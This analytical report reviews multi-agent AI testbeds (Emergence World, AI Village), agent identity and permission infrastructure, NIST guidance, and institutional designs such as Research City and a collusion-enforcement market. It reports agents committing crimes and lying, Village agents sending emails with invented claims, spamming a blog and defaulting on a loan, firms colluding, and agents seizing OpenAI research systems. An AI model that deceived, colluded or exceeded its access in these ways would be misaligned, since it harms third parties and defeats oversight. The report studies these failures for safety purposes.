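In the mixed world, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offences that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents. Emergence AI's total is 352, and neither account explains the difference. Crime eventually levelled off, by which time Mira had cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Akkil and colleagues think the levelling off might reflect growing restraint, while Emergence AI offers the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

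Agents in the mixed world also voted to create a new resident called Lux. The AI administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared, and the surviving agents spent days preparing a welcome. Akkil and colleagues later counted an agent's claim about Lux as misinformation, although the town hall's record suggested that Lux existed.

Totals can mislead when some worlds last much longer than others. The Gemini world had 683 crimes over 150 agent-days (ten agents for 15 days), or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok world had only 183 crimes, but over at most about 40 agent-days, so its rate was about the same or higher, at least 4.6. The Grok agents also told at least 0.10 confirmed lies per agent per day, close to the Claude agents' 0.12.

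The search for lies also showed that automated monitoring can mistake true statements for lies. An AI classifier flagged suspicious statements, and Akkil and colleagues checked them against the records. Of 28 flags in the mixed world, they confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not verify the other 9. In the Gemini world, the classifier flagged an agent's true complaint about theft and arson as a fabrication. A monitor that acted on such flags would punish agents for reporting misconduct.

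### Models, mixtures and early warnings

Akkil and colleagues ran each world "several times" and published one representative run of each. They report that the general outcome was the same every time, though the numbers varied. They do not say how many times they ran each world. The count matters because each world, like each of Vaid's networks, is closer to one observation than to ten.

Suppose a researcher runs two models n times each, and every run of one model collapses while every run of the other survives. If the choice of model made no difference, the chance that n collapses among 2n runs would split so cleanly is

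2 / C(2n, n),

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. With one run each the chance is 100 per cent, since one collapse must fall on one side or the other. It is 10 per cent with three runs each (2/20) and about 3 per cent with four (2/70). If "several" means at least four, the survival of the Claude world and the collapse of the Grok world are good evidence that those two models behave differently in this town. Smaller differences, such as 15 new laws against 12, could easily be chance.

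Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models to save money and used a version of Grok without extended reasoning, so the comparison does not extend to each company's best model. They say they did not design the study to rank models for real use. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, nevertheless called Claude "the safest". Emergence AI, which Angelo describes as an AI start-up serving businesses, says the platform is for making long-term behaviour measurable and that it does not present its findings as causal claims about the models. The company also concludes that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that come with a mathematical proof. That may be right, but the study did not compare worlds with and without such limits.

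The evidence about mixtures is weaker still. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can "learn" unsafe norms from others, because Claude agents committed offences only in the mixed world. All three offences came from one Claude agent, Kade, in one episode. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from it twice. No one burned down Kade's home in the Claude-only world, so Kade may always have been willing to retaliate. The difference could also be due to chance. Kade committed 3 offences in 4,122 actions in the mixed world and none in 1,826 in the Claude-only world. At the mixed-world rate, 1,826 actions would produce 1.3 offences on average, and there would be none about a quarter of the time.

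Offences fell from 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions to 0.4 per cent when they shared a world with agents running other models. Akkil and colleagues take this as a sign that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But Grok agents filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world, and those roles may have been less prone to crime. Agents running the same model also differed greatly there. Of the three Gemini agents, Flora committed 114 offences, Mira 102 and the third only 3. Researchers could separate the effects of model, role and neighbours by rotating the models through the roles over several runs.

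Akkil and colleagues are most hopeful about early warning, because the worlds had visibly diverged within a week. However, two of the five populations had died out by then, so there was little left to predict. Among the rest, the early crime figures would have been a poor guide to survival. By the seventh day the classifier had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world, yet all the Gemini agents survived and most of the mixed group died. The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude world for nine days, then 29 actions from the tenth day on, including all 18 confirmed lies. A fair test of early warning would apply a prediction rule, fixed in advance, to new runs.

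Those late lies are the study's best example of something a short test would have missed. The agents may have drifted, but credits may also have become scarcer, or the agents may have had less to gain from lying earlier. Akkil and colleagues logged every change to the agents' memories, so they could find out which explanation is right by loading the memories from day 1 and day 10 into fresh copies.

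### The AI Village as a field site

AI Digest, a charity that explains AI's abilities to the public, runs the AI Village. Each agent gets a computer, an email account and access to a shared chat, and staff set a new goal roughly every week. *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026), based on observation from outside, describes the project as closer to a field site than a controlled experiment. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and grew to 27 working eight hours a day. Each of the 27 runs on a different model, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, and another 11 agents work in a side village that people can join.

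The Village's agents can bother people who never agreed to take part. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, of which only a few dozen reached a real address. Most of the 300 contained invented claims, such as partnerships with charities. Agents later sent unsolicited thank-you emails, which some recipients considered spam. Staff now require agents to get approval before contacting strangers. Emergence World has no strangers to complain, so nobody would have discovered the need for this rule there.

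Agents can also harm other people's websites. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that one Village agent joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents, and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. This resembles the spam on Moltbook, but here outsiders know which agent was responsible and who runs it. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reports that another agent took out a loan on a prediction market site and decided not to repay it.

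The Village also shows how memory can change agents' behaviour. Kozobarich found that when agents condense their notes, they tend to keep the conclusions but lose the doubts and reasoning. An agent may later read that it "resolved" an issue without knowing that it was never sure. AI Village's staff found one such change by comparing Gemini 3.1's notes before and after it shortened them. Gemini had originally listed some discussion threads to avoid because agents there kept repeating the same points. In the shortened version, it described the threads as a threat to its sanity.

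False beliefs can then spread through the group. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. Every other agent came to believe it was real, and the group lost more than eight hours as a result. Agents write down lessons that might prevent such mistakes, but Kozobarich found that they seldom read one another's guides and often had to relearn the same lessons.

The longest-running example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has been active for 2,038 hours (AI Digest, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*), more than five times as long as a full Emergence World run. In 2025 it kept misclicking buttons and recorded each error as a system fault. Tekofsky thinks these notes led it to expect more faults, and its complaints made other agents doubt their own computers. By 2026 it believed that a hostile adversary was sabotaging it. In June, staff asked the other agents to help, and they persuaded it to run network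 tests. It withdrew the theory the same afternoon (AI Digest, *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!*, 2026).

This looks like drift through memory, and the recovery suggests that other agents can sometimes correct it. But the Village runs only one copy of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would have developed the same belief.

After the July incident, the Village's team argued that its observations could have predicted much of what happened. Village agents had already appointed themselves leaders, formed teams with their own goals and left notes for future agents. The team admits it picked these examples with hindsight, and it had not seen two of the incident's most important features. Village agents did not turn to desperate methods when they faced impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, and the team had not seen them abandon their tasks to gather resources for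 the group. The team suspects this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for success. The Village also provides a group chat, so it can't show whether agents would build a secret channel without one.

### What nobody can rerun

The Village's staff repeated a charity fundraising goal a year later. The agents raised about $2,000 in 2025, and more capable agents raised $510 in 2026. AI Village attributes the fall mainly to people losing interest, since most of the earlier donors had been following the project and could talk to the agents. A fundraiser run by AI was also no longer a novelty. The models, the chat rules and the public had all changed between the two attempts, so the difference is weak evidence about the agents.

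Some parts of the Village are easier to repeat. In one contest, agents competed to win as many games as possible and copied one another's successful choices. When the staff reran the contest without letting agents share through the chat, agents kept playing the first game they found. Tekofsky also reports that a single agent working on a Village goal was usually about as effective as the whole group.

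Researchers could do more with the existing records. AI Digest has opened more than a year of transcripts to researchers, and *Interactive AI explainers* advertises grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying them. A team could load the notes Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in different months into fresh copies of the model, give every copy the same faulty web page and count how many blame an adversary. This would measure drift in an agent with a real history, and would cost far less than running another Village for a year.

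### What an adequate testbed would need

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, which describes what the 2026 funding call is meant to support, asks for testbeds that are scalable, realistic, safe and reproducible, and that produce results that hold outside the testbed. The table turns these aims into checkable minimum requirements. Hundreds of agents is a reasonable minimum because about 1,200 used the message boards in July, and Flint and colleagues found that small groups can settle on different conventions from large ones. The requirement of four runs comes from the calculation above.

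| Requirement | Reasonable minimum | Emergence World | AI Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Hundreds of agents | No: 10 per world | No: 27, plus 11 in the side village |
| Duration | Weeks of work, with many rewrites of memory | Yes: 15 days | Yes: since April 2025 |
| Mixed models | Several models, rotated through the roles | Partly: one mixture, with fixed roles | Partly: 27 models, with one copy of each |
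| Mixed owners | Several parties that control their own agents | No | Partly: agents meet outsiders online, but AI Digest runs them all |
| Realistic tools | The tools that agents use at work | Partly: real web research and code, but a simulated town | Yes |
| Repeatability | At least four published runs from the same starting point | Partly: several runs, one published | No |
| Known ground truth | Complete records to check agents' claims against | Mostly: full logs and a credit ledger | Partly: full transcripts, but no record of what happens outside |

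With more money, Emergence World's builders could fix most of its gaps by adding agents, rotating the models and publishing every run. The Village costs about $10,000 a month even at the smaller size Binksmith describes, so scaling it to hundreds of agents would be expensive but possible.

Mixed ownership is harder to arrange, because several organisations would have to bring agents that the others can't inspect or switch off, and then let an independent evaluator see all the logs afterwards.

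## Identity, permissions and records for agents

Companies that let their agents trade with one another already deal with agents that have different owners, which testbeds don't include. These companies therefore have to rely on systems outside the agents, such as logins, permissions and logs. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call these systems agent infrastructure in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compare training an agent to teaching someone to drive, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer whoever is driving.

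Chan and colleagues identify three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. Shaping interactions means setting the terms on which agents deal with others, for example through shared message formats or a checkpoint where a human can step in. Detecting and remedying harm includes incident reports and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

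A hypothetical order shows what these functions involve. Firm A runs hotels. Its agent orders 200 chairs from firm B's agent for $20,000, to be delivered to a new hotel in Leeds. Firm B's agent hires firm C's delivery agent. The chairs arrive at firm A's hotel in Bristol instead, so the Leeds hotel opens without them.

### Who is placing the order?

Before accepting the order, firm B needs to know that the buyer represents firm A. Chan and colleagues attach an agent ID to an instance, meaning a model running for a particular user with its own memory and tools. The model's name alone would not help firm B, because a fraudster's agent could run on the same model. The agent ID can also link to a legal identity, which requires someone to verify the person or company and then tie the result to the agent or its actions.

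Many agents have a much weaker form of identification. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard for a service to tell the agent from the person. Companies also give agents long-lived API keys, but these don't prove identity because they work for anyone who holds them. A display name is weaker still, as Shapira and colleagues showed when a tester used the name of Ash's owner.

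Better methods exist inside a company. The SPIFFE framework gives each running program its own cryptographic identity, and *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) considers it for agents. Other methods protect access tokens, the digital passes that programs show to a service. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, for example, requires the sender to prove that it also holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

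Agents from different companies can exchange messages and tasks over the web using Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced. An agent's operator publishes a card that lists the agent's skills, its address and how callers must log in. The protocol leaves the login to ordinary web security. A company that receives a request can therefore check the sender's credentials, but it has to learn from another source which company they belong to and whether that company is real.

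A registry could supply this information. NIST reports that many vendors are building systems that support registries of agents, but a list that firm A keeps for its own staff does not help firm B. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, is a natural candidate to provide a link between firms. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) names it among the organisations working on verifiable trust for agents. For now, firms A, B and C would probably have to agree on a registry or exchange credentials in advance.

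### What may each agent do, and who authorised it?

Firm A's agent reaches the company's stock database and payment system through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. MCP mainly relies on an older standard, OAuth, for permissions. Under OAuth, the agent receives a token that grants its holder specific permissions, so the agent never needs the purchasing manager's password.

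These permissions are often too broad. A token that allows "purchases" would let the agent buy 2,000 chairs instead of 200. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific permissions, such as buying furniture from one supplier for up to $20,000. Companies can also enforce limits in the software around the agent. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that does this while the agent runs, with optional monitoring by hardware.

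The manager could instead approve every step, but NIST warns of consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit it by sending people login prompts until they approve one without looking, and an agent that constantly asks for permission may train its owner to approve requests the same way. Approval probably works better for a few important steps, such as the final payment.

The third agent makes permissions harder to manage. To arrange delivery, firm A's agent gives firm B's agent access to the hotels' delivery calendar, and firm B's agent passes that access on to firm C's. A sound rule is that access may shrink when an agent passes it on but may never grow:

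R(C) ⊆ R(B) ⊆ R(A),

where R is the set of things each firm's agent may do in the calendar. Firm A's agent may book or cancel any delivery, for example, while the other two may only book one delivery in Leeds. Firm C's agent then can't book a slot in Bristol. Even so, the rule would have prevented the mistake only if staff in Bristol turned away deliveries without a booking.

Ordinary OAuth tokens do not carry enough information to trace such a chain. Chan and colleagues point out that each token works with a particular service, so it can't link what one agent does at several companies or connect sub-agents to the agent that created them. NIST describes a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to fill part of this gap by passing the details of an authorisation from one program to the next and narrowing them on the way.

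The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, also considers the work unfinished. Its white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, concludes that today's frameworks handle simple cases but lists delegated authority among the harder questions for highly autonomous agents. In a response to NIST in March 2026, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) added that agent systems need detailed information from an identity layer that is still maturing. Firm A's purchase from its own approved supplier may be a simple case, but the delivery is harder because it passes through a company that firm A did not choose.

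### Where did the order go wrong?

Suppose firm A's log shows an order for delivery to Leeds, firm B's log shows that its agent passed the order on correctly, and firm C's log shows an instruction to deliver to Bristol. At least one of the logs is wrong, but the logs alone do not show which.

Signed messages would narrow this down. If firm C can produce an instruction that names Bristol and carries the signature of firm B's agent, the address changed before it reached firm C. If the signed instruction names Leeds, the mistake happened at firm C. This works only if the recipients keep the signed messages and nobody has stolen a signing key. Signatures would not show why the address changed. To find out, firm B might have to open its agent's transcript, which could reveal a model error, a careless employee or a prompt injection.

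Booth and colleagues treat two questions as open: how to keep tamper-proof logs of agents' actions and intent, and how to tie each action to a human's authorisation. Tying actions to an authorisation is harder when an agent runs from an employee's account, because the log may attribute the agent's actions to the employee. Records of intent are harder to trust than records of messages, because an agent's stated reason may not be the real one.

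Records are more likely to be missing when a chain includes more companies. If each company has a 90 per cent chance of keeping usable records, and these chances are independent, the chance of a complete set is 73 per cent for three companies (0.9³ ≈ 0.73) and only 12 per cent for twenty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). In the July incident, investigators could trace messages to their senders because a single company held all the records.

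Good records would also help evaluators. The threshold models in the first section depend on which agents can see one another, and logs that record the sender's and recipient's agent IDs for each message would reveal many of those connections. But most companies would have commercial reasons not to pool their logs.

### Cutting off access and paying for the damage

After the failed delivery, firm A wants to cut off the other two firms' access to its calendar. SCIM is a standard for creating, updating and revoking identities across the systems that support it. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires.

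Passing access along a chain of agents can lengthen this delay. Suppose every token lasts for a time L from when it is issued. Just before its own token expires, firm B's agent could obtain a new one for firm C's agent, so access could continue for almost 2L after firm A issues its last token. With k tokens in a row, access could continue for almost kL, which is nearly ten days for one-day tokens and a chain of ten agents. If a passed-on token must expire no later than the one it came from, the limit stays at L however long the chain is.

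This is one reason to prefer short-lived tokens. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. They are for federal agencies and cloud providers, but firm A could follow them too.

Cancelling a token does not undo the chair transaction. Chan and colleagues suggest rollbacks for reversible mistakes, similar to how banks reverse fraudulent payments. Sellers may resist rollbacks because they can't plan if customers often cancel completed orders. Rollbacks could also make firm A careless about supervising its agent if somebody else always bears the cost of undoing the agent's mistakes. To counter this, Chan and colleagues propose insurance terms such as a deductible, which leaves the agent's user with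 part of the loss.

The firms could protect firm A in advance with a commitment device such as escrow, where a third party holds the $20,000 until the chairs arrive in Leeds. Firm B then has a good reason to fix the delivery, and firm A doesn't have to chase a refund. But escrow covers only the price of the chairs. If the hotel loses $30,000 in bookings because guests have nowhere to sit, somebody still has to decide which firm pays.

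Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems do not settle this. Firm A can use them to find out whom to sue, but whether it wins depends on contracts and liability law.

The other firms' customers may also need a warning. The developer of firm C's agent might never learn about the chairs, because the harm occurred at another company. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents file incident reports themselves. This could be especially useful when the agent at fault runs on its owner's computer, where no service provider can watch it. Someone would have to filter out false reports, though, including those that agents write to damage a competitor. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that existing AI incident reporting systems took reports only from people, and that nothing committed governments or companies to respond to the reports that civil society groups collected.

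### A verified agent can still behave badly

Every mechanism described so far could work perfectly even if the agent using it routinely cheats. An agent ID can prove that firm C runs the delivery agent, but not that the agent reads addresses correctly.

An auditor's certificate could supply some of the missing information, such as which tools an agent can use, how it handles private data or how often a human reviews its work. Chan and colleagues hope customers would favour certified agents, which would reward developers for safety. They warn that some claims may be impossible to verify, especially a promise that an agent will never break a particular rule. A certificate could also become outdated as the agent drifts, so the auditor would need to repeat the tests and withdraw the certificate if the results changed.

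The auditor may be unreliable too. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The same could happen with agents if the least trustworthy ones are the most likely to buy certificates.

Tools need the same scrutiny as agents. Firm A's agent might use an MCP server (a program that offers tools to agents) to look up delivery addresses, and a fault in that server could send the chairs to Bristol even if all three agents worked correctly. The UK AI Security Institute found that the share of such servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6 to 62 per cent in a year. AI-written code isn't necessarily worse, and part of the rise could come from coding tools that leave clearer traces. But if people publish servers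 faster than anyone can review them, verifying who published a server does little to show that it is safe.

Buyers also have little safety information when they choose an agent. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, covered 30 prominent agents. It found no disclosed results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures measure disclosure rather than safety. Still, for most of these agents, firm B could identify the maker without learning how the agent had performed in a safety test.

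### What NIST has issued

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative plans to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols and fund research into security and identity. It does not write binding rules. Its most relevant document for the chair order is the concept paper by Booth and colleagues. The paper proposes a project in which NIST staff would build example systems from commercially available products and publish a practical guide.

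Beyond identity, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to change the term. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, covers agents that break out of their limits during training or testing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants.

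| Document | Date and status | Does it address groups of agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative page | February 2026, statement of plans | It promises research to support secure interactions between agents |
| Identity concept paper | February 2026, draft; comments closed on 2 April | Barely: it covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources |
| Control overlays | Concept paper August 2025; project page updated 20 October 2026 | Planned: systems of several agents are one of five proposed uses, but the only overlay text on offer is an outline for predictive AI |
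| Token guidelines | 15 September 2026, final | No: they protect individual tokens |
| Incident practices | October 2026, voluntary | Partly: they cover incidents that involve "one or more" agents, under one operator |
| Workshop report | November 2026, final | Indirectly: it lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work |

The concept paper's limits matter most for multi-principal populations. NIST chose to begin inside enterprises because they have more control over their agents and can see more of what happens. That scope is sensible for a first project, but it covers firm A's permissions for its own agent and leaves out an order from an unknown buyer. Booth and colleagues say later versions could address public-facing agents. NIST also accepts that consumers' agents are a harder problem because a shop has little or no control over their identity.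 The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is exploring ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user, but the work is at an early stage.

The incident practices come closest to treating a group of agents as a source of risk. They include verifying and strengthening containment before letting agents resume work, and checking that the monitors are reliable. The first of these would have helped OpenAI before it resumed testing in July. The practices best suit a company that can stop every agent involved, so they would be less useful if the agents belonged to several firms.

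NIST is publishing more detailed advice on agent identity. The second post in its series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October, and the agency plans further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March. These documents should make it easier to manage one agent's credentials. NIST has not yet produced a comparable guide for a population whose members have different owners, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* still listed agent identity standards as missing infrastructure in August.

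### Privacy, power and agents that never register

Agent IDs could expose the people behind the agents. If every message could be traced to a person, whistleblowers might stay silent, and anyone who obtained the logs could learn which services a target uses. An attacker could then plant a prompt injection on a website that the target's agent often visits.

Chan and colleagues reply that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. An intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only under agreed conditions, much as internet providers identify customers during criminal investigations. For many purposes, the other side may only need to know that a real person is responsible. This is a good answer for the chair order, where all the parties are companies with little claim to anonymity. It is less reassuring for individuals, because the intermediary's database would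 be an attractive target for hackers. Moltbook exposed its users' email addresses even though it had no such ID system.

A second worry is that whoever runs the ID system could gain power over everyone else. A large platform might refuse to recognise a rival's IDs, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google. A poor system might also be hard to replace once everybody uses it. Chan and colleagues cite the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between networks and accepts any network's claim to have a route to another without checking it. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks such claims.

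Open standards are the usual reply, and many organisations are working on them. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) finds less direct duplication than one might expect between the AI work of these two major web and internet standards bodies, which makes it more likely that their standards will fit together. An open standard lets a marketplace accept a rival's IDs, but a dominant marketplace could still refuse unless customers or regulators object. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged messaging services to work together, but Chan and colleagues are unsure whether similar rules could apply to agents.

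The most serious objection to agent IDs is that dangerous agents may never register. A criminal has no reason to request an ID, and an honest owner may not bother. One owner could also register many agents and pretend they are independent, though an ID system can limit this by tying them all to the same verified company or person.

Chan and colleagues propose making registration useful. Firm B could refuse orders from agents without IDs, or accept them only with payment in advance. Websites could give registered agents a faster channel designed for them and limit how quickly anyone can use the ordinary one. If malicious text began to spread between agents, the site could close the agents' channel and leave the ordinary one open. These incentives are weak at first, when few companies recognise the same IDs, and grow stronger as more do. By contrast, a company can benefit from rollbacks and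 human checkpoints straight away, even if no one else adopts them.

Such incentives work on agents that are trying to trade, but they have much less effect on an agent that can pass for a human and none on one that breaks in. Chan and colleagues note that the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs are unreliable. If an agent has found someone else's working credentials, as one did in July, a service that checks only whether credentials are valid will let it in.

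## Rules designed for agent populations: research societies and markets

An agent ID shows who is behind an agent but gives the agent no reason to behave well. Some researchers hope to supply that reason by designing better institutions, meaning the rules by which members of a group share resources, check one another's work and make decisions. Peer review, auctions and constitutions are human examples. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) argues that the same population can produce very different results under different institutions. If so, an operator could make a population safer by changing its institutions, without retraining the agents.

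### A written ban and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a simulated market. Two AI firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each dominated different products. Earlier experiments had found that language models learn to do this even without being told to collude.

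One version of the market had no rules against collusion, and another included a written ban in each firm's prompt. In the third, a program searched the public market results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list, which also explained how a firm could return to good standing. The program influenced firms only through the consequences of collusion and never changed their decisions itself.

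Each version ran 90 times, with six pairings of models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs without rules (50 per cent) and in 5 runs with enforcement (5.6 per cent). The written ban made no reliable difference.

Written instructions can work, as when a brief warning protected agents against the self-spreading ideas that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied. The difference is probably that an agent loses nothing by ignoring such an idea but gives up profit by obeying a ban on collusion. Enforcement was also fairly easy in this market because it had only two firms. The penalties and the measure of success both relied on visible market patterns, so firms that learned to collude less visibly might have appeared to comply.

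### A research society with a human mayor

In *A Society of Researchers*, Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) cite that result to support a much larger project they built, Research City, a population of AI agents that do machine-learning research and compete for computing power. All three work at Transformer Lab, a Canadian start-up. BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus* reports that the company pitches Primus, the system behind Research City, to AI laboratories that can't hire enough engineers. They therefore have a commercial interest in good results.

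Asaria and colleagues conclude from the July incident that a large population of agents will organise itself whether or not its designers provide an organisation. The evidence for such a general claim is weak, because it comes from one incident in which about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. Still, the possibility is reason enough to try designing the organisation in advance.

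They reject two common alternatives. The first is a planner, an agent that tells all the others what to do and so has to know in advance which questions are worth pursuing. The second is a swarm, whose members share an environment but have no institutions and tend to duplicate one another's work. In one study they cite, only about 5 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Their own design rests on six principles.

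| Principle | How Research City applies it |
|---|---|
| Give agents a purpose, not a goal | Agents aim to advance their field, so a negative result or a reasoned decision to stop counts as an outcome |
| Build institutions, not instructions | All labs depend on the same compute budget, calls for proposals and review panel |
| Govern through allocation, not assignment | A human decides how much compute to offer and for what, and agents decide what to propose |
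| Design for diversity | Some agents favour risky ideas, some extend known results and some try to refute them |
| Make verification an institution | Sceptics compete for compute to check results, and cannot exchange messages with the agents they check |
| Let the society remember | Lead agents keep their identities and records, and a library keeps every funded project |

The evidence for the first principle is a single test. Asaria and colleagues asked one group of agents for a proof, checkable by hand, that would narrow the known range of a famous number in combinatorics. The agents found no proof, did not invent one, and reported where each method stalled. Asaria and colleagues do not report giving the same task to agents with an ordinary goal, which might have been just as honest.

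A human called the mayor starts each round by writing a call for proposals, with a budget and a time limit, and choosing which labs receive it. The lead agents in those labs, called principal investigators, each submit either a proposal or a written argument against doing the work. Three AI judges then score every proposal, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness. The proposals with the best scores receive compute, and any unused compute returns to the pool.

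The reported total of 10,000 researchers includes every agent that has ever done research in the city. Only a few hundred are principal investigators, who compete for compute. The rest work in groups of about a hundred, in which a principal investigator directs a fixed sequence of tasks. The institutions therefore directly govern only the principal investigators, while the other agents are under ordinary management.

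### The 30 per cent saving

The mayor asked the labs to improve the pretraining of language models, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and suggested no method. The labs converged on "growth", building a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab found a small gain but could not say whether to count the compute used to train the small model. Suppose that training from scratch takes 100 units of compute, while growth takes 20 for the small model and 60 for the rest. Growth then saves 40 per cent if the small model's training is excluded and 20 per cent if it is included.

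Another lab proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the compute used to train the small model. It reported that growth could match the quality of training from scratch with about 30 per cent less compute. The lab trained three models with each method, and the gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times the spread among the models trained from scratch. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the set-up could still have affected it. This lab had also rebuilt its training data, and its from-scratch models performed quite differently from the first lab's.

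Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested whether growth still wins when the small model's cost is counted, and their answers differed. Asaria and colleagues describe the city as currently split, without giving the numbers on each side. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question, and no outside reviewers have assessed the papers yet. The disagreement is a reason to doubt the saving, but it also counts in favour of the institutions, because they funded tests that could contradict an attractive result.

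Nobody has compared Research City with a swarm or a planner that had the same amount of compute. Asaria and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to make the comparison. They suspect that a planner could have asked the right question only by guessing beforehand that the accounting mattered. But the first lab's paper stated the accounting question, so a planner that read it could have assigned someone to answer it. The mayor also based each later call on the labs' papers, which is part of what a planner does. The best precedent is a study of 16 agents, in which a network with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents on the same budget.

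The city has already had two problems that its rules did not prevent. First, one small call attracted close to 100 of the about 150 proposals submitted across all calls so far, because writing a proposal takes an agent almost no effort. An application fee or a limit on proposals from each lab might help. Second, an agent looked at the list of jobs running on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The rules kept the labs' identities separate but did not cover the job list, much as OpenAI's test had separated its agents but left them a shared package store.

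Asaria and colleagues regard the total amount of compute as the natural point of human control. Agents asked to improve the city could rewrite its calls, invitations and review criteria, which are all text, but they could not create more compute. This is sensible as long as the agents can't reach other computers. A compute budget would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which took control of parts of the company's research systems in July.

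### When agents write the rules themselves

People wrote the rules for Research City's agents, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own. Rehm, who works at Meta, extended the simulated fishery from the 2024 study that Hammond and colleagues describe.

Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish per round and starves if its catch and savings fall short. After each harvest the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity:

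next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)).

A full lake can therefore supply half its capacity in every round. The five agents need 35 units between them, so a capacity of 100 is plenty. In the other two settings, the capacity falls to 65 or 56 during the game.

In each round, an agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel a member. Software tries the law on a copy of the game and shows the voters what would happen. If a majority approves, the law stays in force for later rounds. The agents cannot change the voting system. In the control runs, agents could talk as usual but could not make laws. Rehm tested each of eight models five times in each condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

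| Final capacity | Sustainable catch | Runs without starvation, no laws | Runs without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| 56 | 28 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |

Laws seem to have helped when fish were plentiful, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5 per cent of the time in a single comparison, and about 21 per cent of the time after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference. The measure is also lenient, because a group that expels members can still count as having survived without starvation.

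In the harshest setting, the final sustainable catch of 28 units is exactly enough for four agents, so a group that expelled one member while the lake was still full could have fed the rest. Agents often proposed expulsions, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion proposals whose preview named someone, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits. Of 118 such expulsion proposals in the harshest setting, 91 would have expelled at least two members rather than one, perhaps because overfishing had already left too little for four.

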